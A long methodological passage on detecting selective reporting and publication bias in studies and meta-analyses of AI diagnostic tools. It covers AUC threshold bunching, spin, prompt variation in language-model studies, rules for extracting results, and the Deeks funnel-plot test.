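The researchers then looked at PLOS ONE, a journal that welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. If editors caused the bunching by rejecting papers with AUCs of 0.69, it should be weaker there, but it was similar. This suggests that authors are the main cause, as does most of the evidence on unpublished conference abstracts. The PLOS ONE result is not conclusive, because some authors may have prepared their papers for a more selective journal first.

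A gap in published AUCs just below 0.7 does not show how it arose. Some researchers may have reanalysed their data until the AUC passed 0.7, which is selective reporting. Others may have obtained 0.69 and never written a paper, which is publication bias.

The sample covers every kind of AUC in health research, including those from prognostic models, ordinary regression and single blood markers, so it isn't evidence about AI or diagnosis in particular. The method also misses inflation that doesn't end near a threshold. A team that reports an AUC of 0.86 when its models' true AUC is 0.80 adds nothing to the bump at 0.8. The bunching therefore shows that many authors care about these thresholds, but it doesn't measure how much the literature overstates accuracy. Nor is an AUC of 0.81 in one paper evidence that its authors reported selectively.

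### Spin in prediction-model papers

Spin is reporting that, intentionally or not, gives readers a better impression of a study than its findings justify. It includes selective reporting, unfair comparisons and overconfident wording.

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues looked for this practice in 62 cancer papers from 2019 in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (2023). All the models were prognostic, and none used imaging. No study had an available protocol, so Dhiman and colleagues could only compare each paper's methods section with its results.

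The two sections didn't match in 15 of the 62 papers (24%). Thirteen of those papers reported analyses that the methods didn't mention. The other two left models out: one reported two of its five planned algorithms, and the other reported only the "most robust" of four. So 3% of the papers had visible omissions, but the true rate could be higher, because a team that tries five models and describes only one in its methods leaves no inconsistency to find.

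Abstracts were less reliable than the main texts. Seven of the 62 abstracts conflicted with the main text, and two of these mentioned only some of the models. One abstract indicated 29 models, while no main text reported more than six. A reviewer who reads only abstracts will miss these conflicts.

Of the 36 papers with more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion, though none had stated comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients it would need. Twenty of the 32 named a best model without reporting the other models' results alongside. Dhiman and colleagues also objected to comparisons between a flexible machine-learning model and a plain logistic regression that could not fit curved relationships. In 35 of the 62 papers (56%), they found words such as "superior" or "accurate" that the evidence didn't support, though that judgement is partly subjective.

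*Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers the 152 studies in Andaur Navarro and colleagues' sample, more than a third of which are diagnostic. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended using the model in daily practice, 20 described models with no external validation. Three-quarters of the abstracts that gave an AUC or a similar figure gave no margin of error.

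Reviewers can now use the SPIN-PM framework to find spin in such papers. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction*, a review protocol from October 2026, specifies its use and sets an AUC threshold of 0.7 on the grounds of "clinical intuition".

### Language models, prompts and repeated runs

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer a diagnostic question without new training. Researchers write an instruction, called a prompt, and each rewording is in effect another model to try. Trying one costs very little. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, spent $25 to $40 running 5,000 chest X-rays through OpenAI's GPT-4o.

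Researchers in one study asked three models to find tubes and catheters on X-rays, and tested three prompts on 103 of the images. GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was 32% with a short prompt and 80% with one that told it to reason step by step. For feeding tubes, it ranged from 24% to 85%. The short prompt worked better for a heart catheter, raising GPT-4o's sensitivity from 40% to 60% and that of Google's Gemini from 20% to 70%. A team that reported only the best prompt for each device would have claimed accuracy that no single prompt achieved. Some of these percentages are probably based on few images, and stronger models are now available.

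Güzel and colleagues avoided the problem in their main analysis by choosing their prompt using 200 X-rays that were not among the 4,813 they used to measure accuracy.

A higher sensitivity may also come at the expense of specificity. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* gives results for all 12 combinations of four models and three prompts. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

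| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 54% | 91% | 0.45 |
| With background information | 57% | 87% | 0.44 |
| With worked examples | 63% | 75% | 0.38 |

If an abstract gave only sensitivity, the third prompt would look best, though it has the lowest Youden's index. The full table lets a reader see the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

The same prompt can also give different answers on different days. Güzel and colleagues ran 50 X-rays three times. With GPT-4o, agreement between runs, measured by kappa, was only 0.30 for breathing tubes and 0.20 for feeding tubes, compared with 0.85 and 0.79 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used each company's default settings, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

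*LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, found much less variation. Most models scored the same or nearly the same in three runs, usually with the temperature at zero, and adding worked examples to the prompt made little difference to most of them. The two findings are compatible because individual answers can change from run to run while gains and losses cancel out, leaving the overall score almost the same. Picking the best of three runs is therefore likely to matter less than picking the best of many prompts, at least with a large test set.

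Evidence from outside medicine suggests that developers tend to publish scores from favourable prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks with six models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. Most of the models' published scores were above the median across those prompts, although some were well below it. When one model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), on using language models to label text, found that the best prompt outscored the average reasonable one by 5 percentage points or more on some tasks.

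Medical papers seldom give enough detail to check whether they report only their best model. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 56 (23%) stated how many times the team put each question to the model, and 101 (41%) printed the full prompts. Of the 82 that compared three or more models or human readers, 15 adjusted their P values for the number of comparisons. The share with full prompts fell from 52% to 30% after a reporting checklist appeared in July 2024, but many of the later studies must have been finished before then.

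### Signs a reader can check

| What to check | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | None, or one that postdates the analysis | Most prediction studies have no protocol |
| Number of models tried | The paper gives no count | The team tested one existing product |
| Methods against results | The methods name five algorithms and the results cover two | The rest are in a supplement |
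| Abstract against methods | The abstract cites a different model, sample size or outcome | An editing error |
| How the team chose the winner | It compared the models on the test set | It then tested the winner on new patients |
| Threshold, split or subgroup | An unusual choice with no reason given | The team fixed it on the training data |
| Measures | Only the most flattering one appears | The journal's word limit |
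| Language models | No full prompt, or no number of runs | The team used a single prompt, once |

A missing protocol is a weak sign that a study reports only its best model, because none of the 62 cancer papers had one. Results that leave out models named in the methods are a stronger sign, though only two of the 62 papers had such omissions. Checking which patients the team used to choose the best model is usually most useful, because a team that tried 100 models and chose among them on separate data may have an unbiased result.

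A near-perfect AUC can be a sign of problems other than reporting only the best model. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) discusses an appendicitis model with an AUC of about 0.996 in 3,000 children outside its development group. Picking the best of many models can't explain such a high value, because with so many patients chance would move the AUC by less than 0.01. Bašković and Pogorelić suspect that the patients were easy to classify, since most of the children had already gone to surgery, or that there was leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training.

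When a paper compares its models on the test set, the reader can estimate how much the best result may be overstated. Suppose the best of ten models has an AUC of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The interval is about four standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.04. If the ten models were equally good, the table of excesses gives an overstatement between about 0.03 and 0.06, and the true AUC is more likely to be between 0.82 and 0.85. If the paper doesn't give the number of models, the reader can try 5 and then 30, which gives an overstatement between 0.02 and 0.08.

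## Choosing which result to extract from each study

Even when a paper reports every model tested, a reviewer can reintroduce selection by extracting only the best one. A paper on an AI tool may contain a dozen two-by-two tables because the team tested several models on more than one patient group or at more than one threshold. The usual pooling methods need one table per study. *Evidence synthesis of diagnostic test accuracy for decision making* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024), guidance for the body that advises England's health service, starts with methods that use a single estimate of sensitivity and specificity from each study. The reviewer has to choose one table or use a method that can handle several.

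### Pooling the best of five models

Suppose five studies each test five models. Every model has a true AUC of 0.80, each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.04, and the errors are independent. The highest measured AUC in each study will then be 0.847 on average.

If a reviewer extracts the best model from each study, the pooled AUC will be about 0.85. Its standard error appears to be 0.04/√5, or 0.018, so the nominal 95% confidence interval, which ignores the selection, runs from 0.81 to 0.88 and excludes the true value of 0.80. The whole interval would lie above 0.80 in about five out of six such meta-analyses, compared with one in 40 without selection.

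Adding studies makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around an inflated estimate. It runs from 0.83 to 0.86 with 20 studies and from 0.84 to 0.85 with 100. The best of five results also varies less between studies than a single model's result does (a standard deviation of 0.027 instead of 0.04), so a reviewer who checks whether the studies disagree will find less disagreement than chance should produce.

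With errors correlated at 0.8, as in the earlier example of models tested on the same patients, the best model averages 0.82 and the five-study interval includes the true value. It would take 15 studies for the interval to exclude it. The table shows what different extraction rules would give on average:

| What the reviewer extracts from each study | Pooled AUC, independent errors | Pooled AUC, errors correlated at 0.8 |
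|---|---|---|
| The best model | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.88) | 0.82 (0.79 to 0.86) |
| One model, chosen without regard to the results | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) | 0.80 (0.76 to 0.84) |
| All five models, treated as independent | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) |
| All five models, allowing for shared patients | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |

Treating all the models as independent gives the right average, but with correlated errors the 95% confidence interval is only half as wide as it should be, so it would contain the true value about two-thirds of the time.

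If a study's authors chose their recommended model by comparing results on the test patients, extracting that model amounts to extracting the best one. This does not apply if they chose it using other patients.

### The rules that reviewers use

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu et al., 2019), an influential early review, covered 82 studies of AI that reads medical images. Only 14 tested the AI and professionals on the same patients, drawn from outside the development data. Liu et al. pooled the contingency table with the highest accuracy from each of these 14 studies. Sensitivity was 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for professionals, and specificity was 92.5% for AI and 90.5% for professionals. They concluded that AI and professionals performed equivalently.

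Extracting only the best table from each study favours whichever side has more tables to choose from, which is often the AI. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 29 tables for AI and 18 for clinicians from the 11 studies that compared the two. If it had used only the best table for each side from each study, chance would have inflated the AI's results more than the clinicians'.

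Which table is best also depends on the measure used to compare them. Suppose a test set has 50 patients with the disease and 450 without. One model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it classifies 450 of the 500 correctly. Another has 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and it classifies 462 correctly. A reviewer who picks the table with the highest accuracy will choose the second model, even though it misses 20 patients with the disease and the first misses 5.

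There is a reasonable argument for extracting results for only one model per study. A hospital will install only one, and an average that includes abandoned prototypes does not reflect the performance of any available tool. These reasons support extracting results for the final model, rather than the one that scored highest on the test patients.

*Accuracy of Deep Learning in Diagnosing Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* took only the result for the primary, final model when a study tested several models on one group of patients. It counted separate groups of patients separately. The weakness is that researchers may have decided which model was final after seeing how all of them performed on those same patients.

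Other reviewers extract every table from each study. Xue and colleagues assumed that several tables from one study were "independent of each other", and *Distinguish the Value of the Benign Nevus and Melanomas Using Machine Learning* makes the same assumption in almost the same words. *Convolution neural network for the diagnosis of wireless capsule endoscopy* also makes this assumption but extracts only the table with the highest overall accuracy. The assumption is irrelevant with one table per study, but selecting the most accurate table can inflate the review's estimate of accuracy.

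Luengo Gómez, García Cerezo and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of MRI-Based Radiomics in Predicting the Pathological Nodal Status*, entered every model separately. The 16 studies they included, on whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, produced about 39 entries. This kept weak results in the review, including a model with an AUC of 0.56 and another with a Youden's index of 0.01, but it also made the results look more precise than they were. If each study supplied an equal number of entries and their errors correlated at 0.8, the true margin of error would be about one and a half times the stated one.

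Another option is to average a study's results. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled 83 studies of chatbots and similar systems published up to June 2024. When an article gave results for several prompts with the same model, they averaged them. They found that the AI gave the right diagnosis in 52.1% of cases (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%), though stronger models have since replaced the ones they covered.

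Averaging across prompts prevents the reviewer from picking one that makes the tool look good, but it can't correct for prompts that the original team didn't report. It can also give a result that no single prompt achieved, such as the average of 58% sensitivity and 84% specificity for GPT-4o's three prompts in the eye-screening example.

Takita and colleagues kept results for different AI models separate, and one of the studies they included tested 12 models on the same 80 cases. In their methods section, they describe adjusting for medical specialty, type of task, type of test data, risk of bias and publication status, but don't mention adjusting for models that shared cases. Without such an adjustment, the interval around 52.1% is probably too narrow.

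Statistical models can allow for several results coming from the same study. *Machine learning in the prediction of treatment response for emotional disorders*, which covers treatment outcomes and not diagnosis, used a multilevel model. This separates variation between studies from variation among results within a study, so a study with ten models doesn't count as ten studies. It accounts only approximately for the overlap in patients between those results.

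Nikoloulopoulos (2024), in *Joint meta-analysis of two diagnostic tests*, models the overlap directly, but his method needs the number of patients with each combination of results, such as positive on both tests or positive on only one. Separate two-by-two tables for each test don't contain these counts. If two models each catch 40 of 50 sick patients, they may miss the same 10 people or 20 different ones, and their tables will be the same in both cases.

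### Reviews that pooled their data both ways

Some reviewers have pooled every table and then repeated the analysis with only the best table from each study. Xue and colleagues did this, as did Wei, Tan and colleagues (2023) in their liver cancer review, *Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image-Based Hepatocellular Carcinoma Diagnosis*. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for the Detection and Segmentation* of thyroid nodules and *Performance of deep learning algorithms to distinguish high-grade glioma from low-grade glioma*, on brain tumours, also report both results.

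| Task | Tables and studies | Sensitivity and specificity, all tables | Sensitivity and specificity, best tables | Rise in Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing liver cancer | 102 from 30 | 89%, 90% | 93%, 95% | 0.09 |
| Outlining thyroid nodules | 48 from 14 | 82%, 95% | 87%, 96% | 0.06 |
| Detecting thyroid nodules | 61 from 26 | 91%, 89% | 93%, 90% | 0.03 |
| Detecting breast and cervical cancer | 55 from 20 | 88%, 84% | 89%, 85% | 0.02 |
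| Grading brain tumours | 54 from 33 | 94%, 93% | 94%, 94% | 0.01 |

The choice of table made almost no difference for brain tumours, where most studies can have supplied only one or two tables. It mattered most for liver cancer, where the share of cancers missed fell from 11% to 7% and the share of false alarms fell from 10% to 5%, with the same studies included.

Part of the liver cancer gap comes from how the studies were weighted. Six studies used scans without contrast dye, which gave a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 80%, compared with 92% and 94% for scans with dye. Those six studies were a fifth of the total but supplied 30 of the 102 tables, so they had more weight when Wei and colleagues pooled all the tables. Giving each study equal weight would raise sensitivity by about 1 percentage point and specificity by about 1.5. The remaining rise of roughly 3 points in each comes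 from choosing the best tables.

Nobody can tell from these figures how much of that remainder is luck, since some of the chosen models may really have been better. The figure for all tables may also be wrong, because it includes prototypes that the authors never meant anyone to use and leaves out any models they didn't report. Still, readers who see both results know how much the answer depends on the reviewer's choice.

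### Setting the rule in advance

The safest course is to write the order of preference into the protocol before extracting any results. For a review of AI tools, it could read:

1. Use results counted per patient, not per image, where a study gives both.
2. Prefer patients from a different hospital or period than those used to build the model.
3. Take the model and threshold that the authors fixed before testing on those patients.
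4. If the authors compared several models on the test patients, leave out any that the methods section describes as baselines and take the one with the median Youden's index. With an even number, take the lower of the middle two.
5. Repeat the analysis with the best table from each study and report both results.

Counting per patient matters because counting images can make a study look far more precise than it is. One study in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* tested its software on 32,768 small tiles cut from slides, while the median test set among studies that reported one was 113 whole slides. Tiles from the same slide resemble each other, so they carry much less information than the same number of patients. *What Are Computer‐Assisted Methods Achieving in Fine‐Needle Aspiration Cytology of the Pancreas?* pooled image-level and patient-level studies separately for this reason.

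The choice of test patients can raise or lower the result. In the breast and cervical cancer review, sensitivity was 89% on internal data and 83% on external data. In the liver cancer review, sensitivity was higher on external data (93% compared with 89%), but specificity was lower (83% compared with 90%). Only 10 of that review's 102 tables were external, so this comparison is uncertain.

Taking the median will understate accuracy when one model really is better than the others, so the protocol also includes the best tables. The choice hardly matters if the two pooled figures are close, but if they are far apart, the reviewer should say so next to the headline figure.

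### Studies with no usable table

Reviewers could not get a usable two-by-two table from 52 of the 100 studies in the digital pathology review, 18 of 48 in the liver cancer review, 15 of 35 in the breast and cervical cancer review and 13 of 82 in Liu and colleagues' review. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* found that most of its studies did not give one.

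These results are missing data and can bias the pooled figure as unpublished studies can. If the 52 pathology studies had an average sensitivity 5 points lower than the other 48, the pooled figure would be 2.6 points too high. The direction of the bias isn't certain, because some teams omit the tables out of habit. Xue and colleagues note that some studies in computer science journals reported only measures such as precision and the F1 score. But a team whose tool has poor specificity may also prefer a measure that hides it.

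The reviewer should first ask the authors to fill in the empty table and to share a spreadsheet with one row per test patient, giving the true diagnosis and every model's score but nothing that identifies the patient. With the spreadsheet, the reviewer can build a table at any threshold and see which patients several models got wrong. Some hospitals won't allow this, so the reviewer should mention that the four counts alone would still help.

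If the authors don't reply, the reviewer can often reconstruct the table from published figures, as in the tricuspid example. If the paper gives sensitivity and specificity but only the total number of patients, overall accuracy can supply the missing split:

share with the disease = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

In the first example in this reference, sensitivity was 80%, specificity was 90% and accuracy was 87.5%. The formula correctly gives a prevalence of 25%, or 50 of the 200 patients. But if the paper had rounded accuracy to 88%, the formula would give 40 patients, and if it had rounded down to 87%, the formula would give 60. Rounding causes larger errors when sensitivity and specificity are closer together.

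Some measures can't be converted. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive results that are correct) and doesn't count the healthy people whom the tool correctly clears. In the same example, F1 is 0.76. If the tool had cleared 1,350 healthy people instead of 135, specificity would rise from 90% to 99%, but F1 would still be 0.76. A reviewer can't calculate specificity from F1 without knowing the number of healthy patients.

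A reviewer can't build a two-by-two table from an AUC either, but can pool AUCs separately. Luengo Gómez and colleagues did this, estimating missing standard errors with Hanley and McNeil's formula, which needs only the AUC and the numbers of patients with and without the disease. For an AUC of 0.80 with 60 patients in each group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.041.

Simple checks can catch many errors in reconstructed tables:

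- **Whole patients.** No model can have a sensitivity of 83% on 50 patients, because 41 correct is 82% and 42 is 84%. The paper may have counted images, or the figure may come from another test set.
- **Agreement with the AUC.** The AUC can't be lower than sensitivity multiplied by specificity on the same patients. Luengo Gómez and colleagues list a model with a Youden's index of 0.94, which implies an AUC of at least 0.94, yet the highest AUC they pooled was 0.92. Either that model's AUC was not in the pool or one of the figures is wrong.
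- **The mix of patients.** For one study that didn't say how many test patients had cancer in their lymph nodes, Luengo Gómez and colleagues assumed the same share as in the training group. That is reasonable after a random split but riskier if the team split patients by date.

Reviewers must also decide how to handle tools that distinguish between several diseases. The digital pathology review merged these tools' results into "disease" and "no disease", and excluded studies that had no disease-free group. Merging can overstate a tool's accuracy, because a slide of one cancer that the software labels as another still counts as a true positive. Mean sensitivity was 95% in the studies with several categories and 91% in the others, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

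The review's main table should list any results that are still missing, with the reason and any accuracy figure the study did report. The digital pathology review put the best available figure for each unpooled study in a supplement and described these results as promising. But a study's best figure isn't comparable with a pooled one, and many readers never open the supplement.

The reviewer can also work out how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. Pooled sensitivity across 48 of the 100 digital pathology studies was 96.3%. If all 100 studies had equal weight and the other 52 averaged 90%, the overall figure would be 93%. Those 52 would have to average about 84% to bring it down to 90%. A reader who knows the field can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can guess the direction and size of the bias from a note that "52 studies had insufficient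 data".

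## Testing for missing studies with a funnel plot

Once reviewers have extracted one result per study, they can use a funnel plot to look for signs of missing studies. The plot shows each study as a point, with its reported accuracy on one axis and its size or precision on the other. Large studies should lie close to the average, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If teams publish only the good results from small studies, one side of the funnel's wide end is empty.

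In the earlier example, where teams published only sensitivities above the true 80%, the average published sensitivity was about 3 points higher for studies with 50 sick patients than for studies with 500. A funnel plot can reveal that difference, but not a bias that inflates the results of small and large studies by the same amount.

### Why the usual tests mislead

Because people disagree about whether a plot looks lopsided, reviewers usually add a statistical test. Egger's test fits a line relating each study's result to its standard error and checks whether the line slopes. Begg's test checks whether the ranking of studies by result matches their ranking by precision. Statisticians developed both tests for trials of treatments.

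For diagnostic tests, reviewers usually plot the natural logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number and changes fairly little with the threshold. The standard error of this logarithm is the square root of (1/TP + 1/FN + 1/FP + 1/TN), where TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The smallest counts affect the standard error most, and in a good test these are the false negatives and false positives.

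Suppose two teams test the same tool, each on 50 patients with the disease and 50 without, and one is luckier than the other:

| | Correct with disease | Correct without disease | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckier team | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 245 | 5.50 | 0.84 |
| Unluckier team | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 38 | 3.63 | 0.58 |

The studies are the same size, but the one that got a better result by chance has the larger standard error because it has fewer errors. On a plot against standard error, it looks like a smaller study with a better result, the same pattern publication bias would produce. In a typical drug trial, chance barely changes the standard error. If 25 of 50 patients on placebo and 20 of 50 on the drug fall ill, the standard error is 0.40, and if only 17 on the drug fall ill, it is 0.41.

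Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, measured how often this causes false alarms. They simulated meta-analyses of 20 studies, each with 20 to 2,000 patients and none missing, and ran 10,000 for each situation. A sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of them. These are the rates for a very accurate test, with an odds ratio of 231:

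| Simulated situation | Egger's test | Deeks and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that favours specificity (71% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| Only 5% of patients have the disease | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy really differs between studies | 24.4% | 1.5% |

Begg's test gave false alarms in 15.8% of the simulations with few diseased patients and 13.0% of those with varying accuracy. AI studies often combine high accuracy, few diseased patients and results that vary widely.

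Deeks and colleagues also re-examined 14 studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. Egger's test gave P = 0.006, apparently strong evidence of asymmetry, while their own test gave P = 0.89. Two studies caused most of the difference. Both had a specificity of 100%, which gave them by far the largest standard errors, although they were average in size. Without them, Egger's P value rose to 0.09.

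### The test of Deeks and colleagues, step by step

The test replaces the standard error with a measure that depends only on the number of patients in the study. For example, consider a study of 50 diseased and 450 non-diseased patients in which the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

1. Calculate the diagnostic odds ratio. The tool flags 45 diseased patients and misses 5, and it clears 405 non-diseased patients and flags 45. The odds ratio is (45 × 405) / (5 × 45), or 81.
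2. Take the natural logarithm, which is 4.39. If any of the four counts is zero, reviewers usually add 0.5 to all four before step 1.
3. Calculate the effective sample size, 4 × diseased × non-diseased ÷ (diseased + non-diseased). Here it is 4 × 50 × 450 ÷ 500, or 180.
4. Divide 1 by the square root of the effective sample size. Here that is 1/√180, or 0.075.
5. Do the same for every study, then fit a straight line that predicts the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, weighting each study by its effective sample size.
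6. Test whether the slope of the line differs from zero. The usual cut-off is P below 0.10, not 0.05, because the test often misses real asymmetry.

An effective sample size of 180 means that the 500 patients provide about as much information about accuracy as 90 diseased and 90 non-diseased patients would. Adding more non-diseased patients hardly helps, because with 50 diseased patients the effective size can never exceed 200.

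For AI tools, the reviewer should count only the test patients when calculating the effective sample size. In the tricuspid study by Cinq-Mars and colleagues, 450 of the 5,538 test patients had the condition, which gives an effective size of 1,654.

The slope shows the size and direction of the asymmetry. A slope of 10 would mean that studies with an effective size of 100 have a log odds ratio 0.5 higher than studies with an effective size of 400, or an odds ratio about 1.65 times as high. A negative slope would mean that larger studies report better results, the opposite of what we expect if small studies with weak results are missing. A two-sided P value does not show whether the slope is positive or negative, so a review should report the slope as well.

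The choice of test makes a considerable difference. *Asymmetric funnel plots and publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy* (Song, Khan and colleagues, 2002) collected 28 meta-analyses, all too old to involve modern AI. When Deeks and colleagues re-tested them at the 0.10 level, Egger's test was significant in 12 and their own test in 3. Chance alone would produce about 3 significant results in 28 tests, so Deeks' test gives little evidence of asymmetry in these meta-analyses. This doesn't show that publication bias is rare, because the test can easily miss it.

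### Why the test misses real bias

Deeks and colleagues found that their test had reasonable power (the chance of detecting a real effect) when the tool was equally accurate in every study. When accuracy varied between studies for reasons other than chance, the power of every test they tried fell rapidly.

To see why, suppose the typical odds ratio is 81 and teams publish only results above it. Some studies have 50 patients with the disease and 50 without, and others have 500 of each. The table gives the typical published odds ratio when every study has the same true accuracy, and when the true log odds ratio varies between studies with a standard deviation of 1.3.

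| | Small studies | Large studies | Gap between them on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true accuracy everywhere | 138 | 96 | 0.36 |
| True accuracy varies | 260 | 232 | 0.12 |

When accuracy varies between hospitals, the bias is much larger, but the gap the test measures shrinks to a third of its size. A tool that really performs poorly at one hospital will look poor in a large study as well as a small one. If teams leave both unpublished, nearly all the published results are too high and the funnel stays almost symmetrical.

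The number of studies matters too. The next table shows roughly how much of the variation in results study size would have to explain for the test to have an 80% chance of reaching P below 0.10. (The calculation treats all studies as equally weighted.)

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Share of variation that study size must explain |
|---|---|
| 8 | 65% |
| 13 | 43% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 15% |

In reviews of AI diagnostic tools, the type of scan, the mix of patients and the software all affect accuracy, so study size is unlikely to explain 65% of the variation.

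In *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis*, Bürkner and Doebler (2022) simulated several tests with four measures of accuracy. They concluded that tests based on regression or rank correlation "cannot be recommended", because they either give too many false alarms or have too little power. For meta-analyses with enough studies, they preferred to apply trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing, to the log odds ratio. Cochrane's handbook for diagnostic reviews favours the test of Deeks and colleagues, but warns that its power is low when odds ratios vary. Both positions imply that a non-significant result from a small, varied set of studies is weak evidence that no studies are missing.

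Because the test uses the odds ratio, it can also overlook a bias that mainly affects sensitivity. In one of Deeks and colleagues' simulations, half the studies were missing, with low-sensitivity studies more likely to be among them. Pooled sensitivity rose from 87% to 94% and pooled specificity fell from 86% to 75%, but the odds ratio, which the funnel plot shows, rose only from 37 to 44. A reader relying on the pooled sensitivity would seriously underestimate how many cancers a tool misses.

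### Other causes of a lopsided funnel

A significant result means that accuracy is related to study size. Missing studies are one possible reason, and AI research offers several others.

- **Thresholds.** Bürkner and Doebler point out that differences in thresholds can look like publication bias or hide it. The odds ratio reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because for some tests it changes with the threshold.
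- **Easier patients.** A small study may compare obvious cases with healthy volunteers, while a large one takes everyone referred for a scan. The small study's higher accuracy is then real, but it applies to patients whom doctors would rarely need help with.
- **Overfitting.** This affects small studies most. If they also measure accuracy on their training patients, their results will be too high even if every team publishes.
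- **Larger training sets.** Teams with many test patients usually have many training patients too, and their tools may really be better. This makes large studies look good and can cancel out the effect of missing weak small studies.
- **Poor quality in large studies.** Deeks and colleagues note that a large study of old clinical records may be more biased than a small one that recruits patients carefully. Large studies may also lack the money to confirm every diagnosis.

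Deeks and colleagues suggest using different symbols or colours for different kinds of study. In a review of AI tools, a reviewer could mark studies with external validation, or those that used the same public dataset. If the small studies with the best results all lack external validation, missing studies aren't the only plausible explanation for an asymmetric plot.

### Four results from AI reviews

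In their meta-analysis of AI for tricuspid regurgitation, Eini and colleagues ran the Deeks test on eight studies and got P = 0.766. They acknowledged that the number of studies was small and that the result couldn't rule out selective reporting, but still wrote that the test suggested "minimal publication bias".

The result is too weak to support that conclusion. The confidence interval around the reviewers' pooled log odds ratio implies a standard deviation between studies of about 1.3, so one study might have an odds ratio of 6 and another 90. With this much variation, if half the studies were small and overstated sensitivity and specificity by about 3 points each (86% instead of 83%), the reviewers would need about 170 studies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The studies also differ little in precision, since even the smallest test sets contained several hundred patients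 or scans. One project appears in the plot twice, as an abstract and as an article.

Kocak, Mese and Ates Kus (2025), in *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas*, pooled 11 studies of software for distinguishing a returning brain tumour from damage caused by radiotherapy. Egger's test gave P = 0.051, and the abstract reports "no statistical publication bias". Reviewers often use a cut-off of 0.10 for these tests, under which this result would count as evidence of asymmetry. A subgroup of higher-quality studies with separate test patients gave P = 0.044, which is practically the same result even though it falls below 0.05.

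Kocak and colleagues looked beyond the P value, noting that 10 of the 11 studies, and 26 of the 27 in the wider review, reached positive conclusions about radiomics. They warned of a strong tendency to publish positive results. Their caution is sensible, but the count doesn't prove that unpublished negative studies exist. Frank and colleagues also found positive conclusions in about nine in ten of the imaging manuscripts they examined, before editors had accepted or rejected any of them. Thirteen of the 27 radiomics papers didn't compare the software with anything else, such as a radiologist's reading, which made a positive conclusion easier to reach.

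The glioma result has another problem. The reviewers applied Egger's test to the AUC, whose standard error falls as the result improves, whereas that of the log odds ratio rises. With 48 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.056 for an AUC of 0.65 and 0.023 for an AUC of 0.95. Better results therefore look more precise, which can hide a surplus of good results from small studies.

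This may explain a puzzling result in Cavallo, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025), *CT and MRI radiomics in cardiovascular risk prediction*. The review covers predicting heart attacks and similar events as well as reduced blood flow to the heart, so much of it concerns prognosis. Egger's test on ten AUCs gave P = 0.017, and the reviewers concluded that publication bias was possible and poor results were probably underreported.

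But the asymmetry is in the opposite direction from what publication bias would produce. The three least precise analyses had an average AUC of 0.71, and the three most precise had an average of 0.85. The reviewers' trim-and-fill analysis added three hypothetical studies with high AUCs. If publication bias caused the pattern, teams would have been hiding their best results, which is hard to believe. The reviewers also found no clear link between AUC and the number of patients (P = 0.47).

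The smallest study, with 96 patients and an AUC of 0.95, probably has too much influence as well. Cavallo and colleagues list its standard error as 0.015, about two-thirds of what we would expect for that many patients, which makes it look like the most precise study.

The review by Hanis, Islam and Musa (2022), *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine Learning Models on Mammography in Breast Cancer Classification*, found clear asymmetry with the Deeks test (P = 0.002). However, its funnel plot has 68 points from only 36 studies, because the reviewers entered several models from some studies separately. Treating models tested on the same patients as independent makes the P value too small. Even if the models within each study were complete duplicates, the P value would be about 0.03, still below the cut-off.

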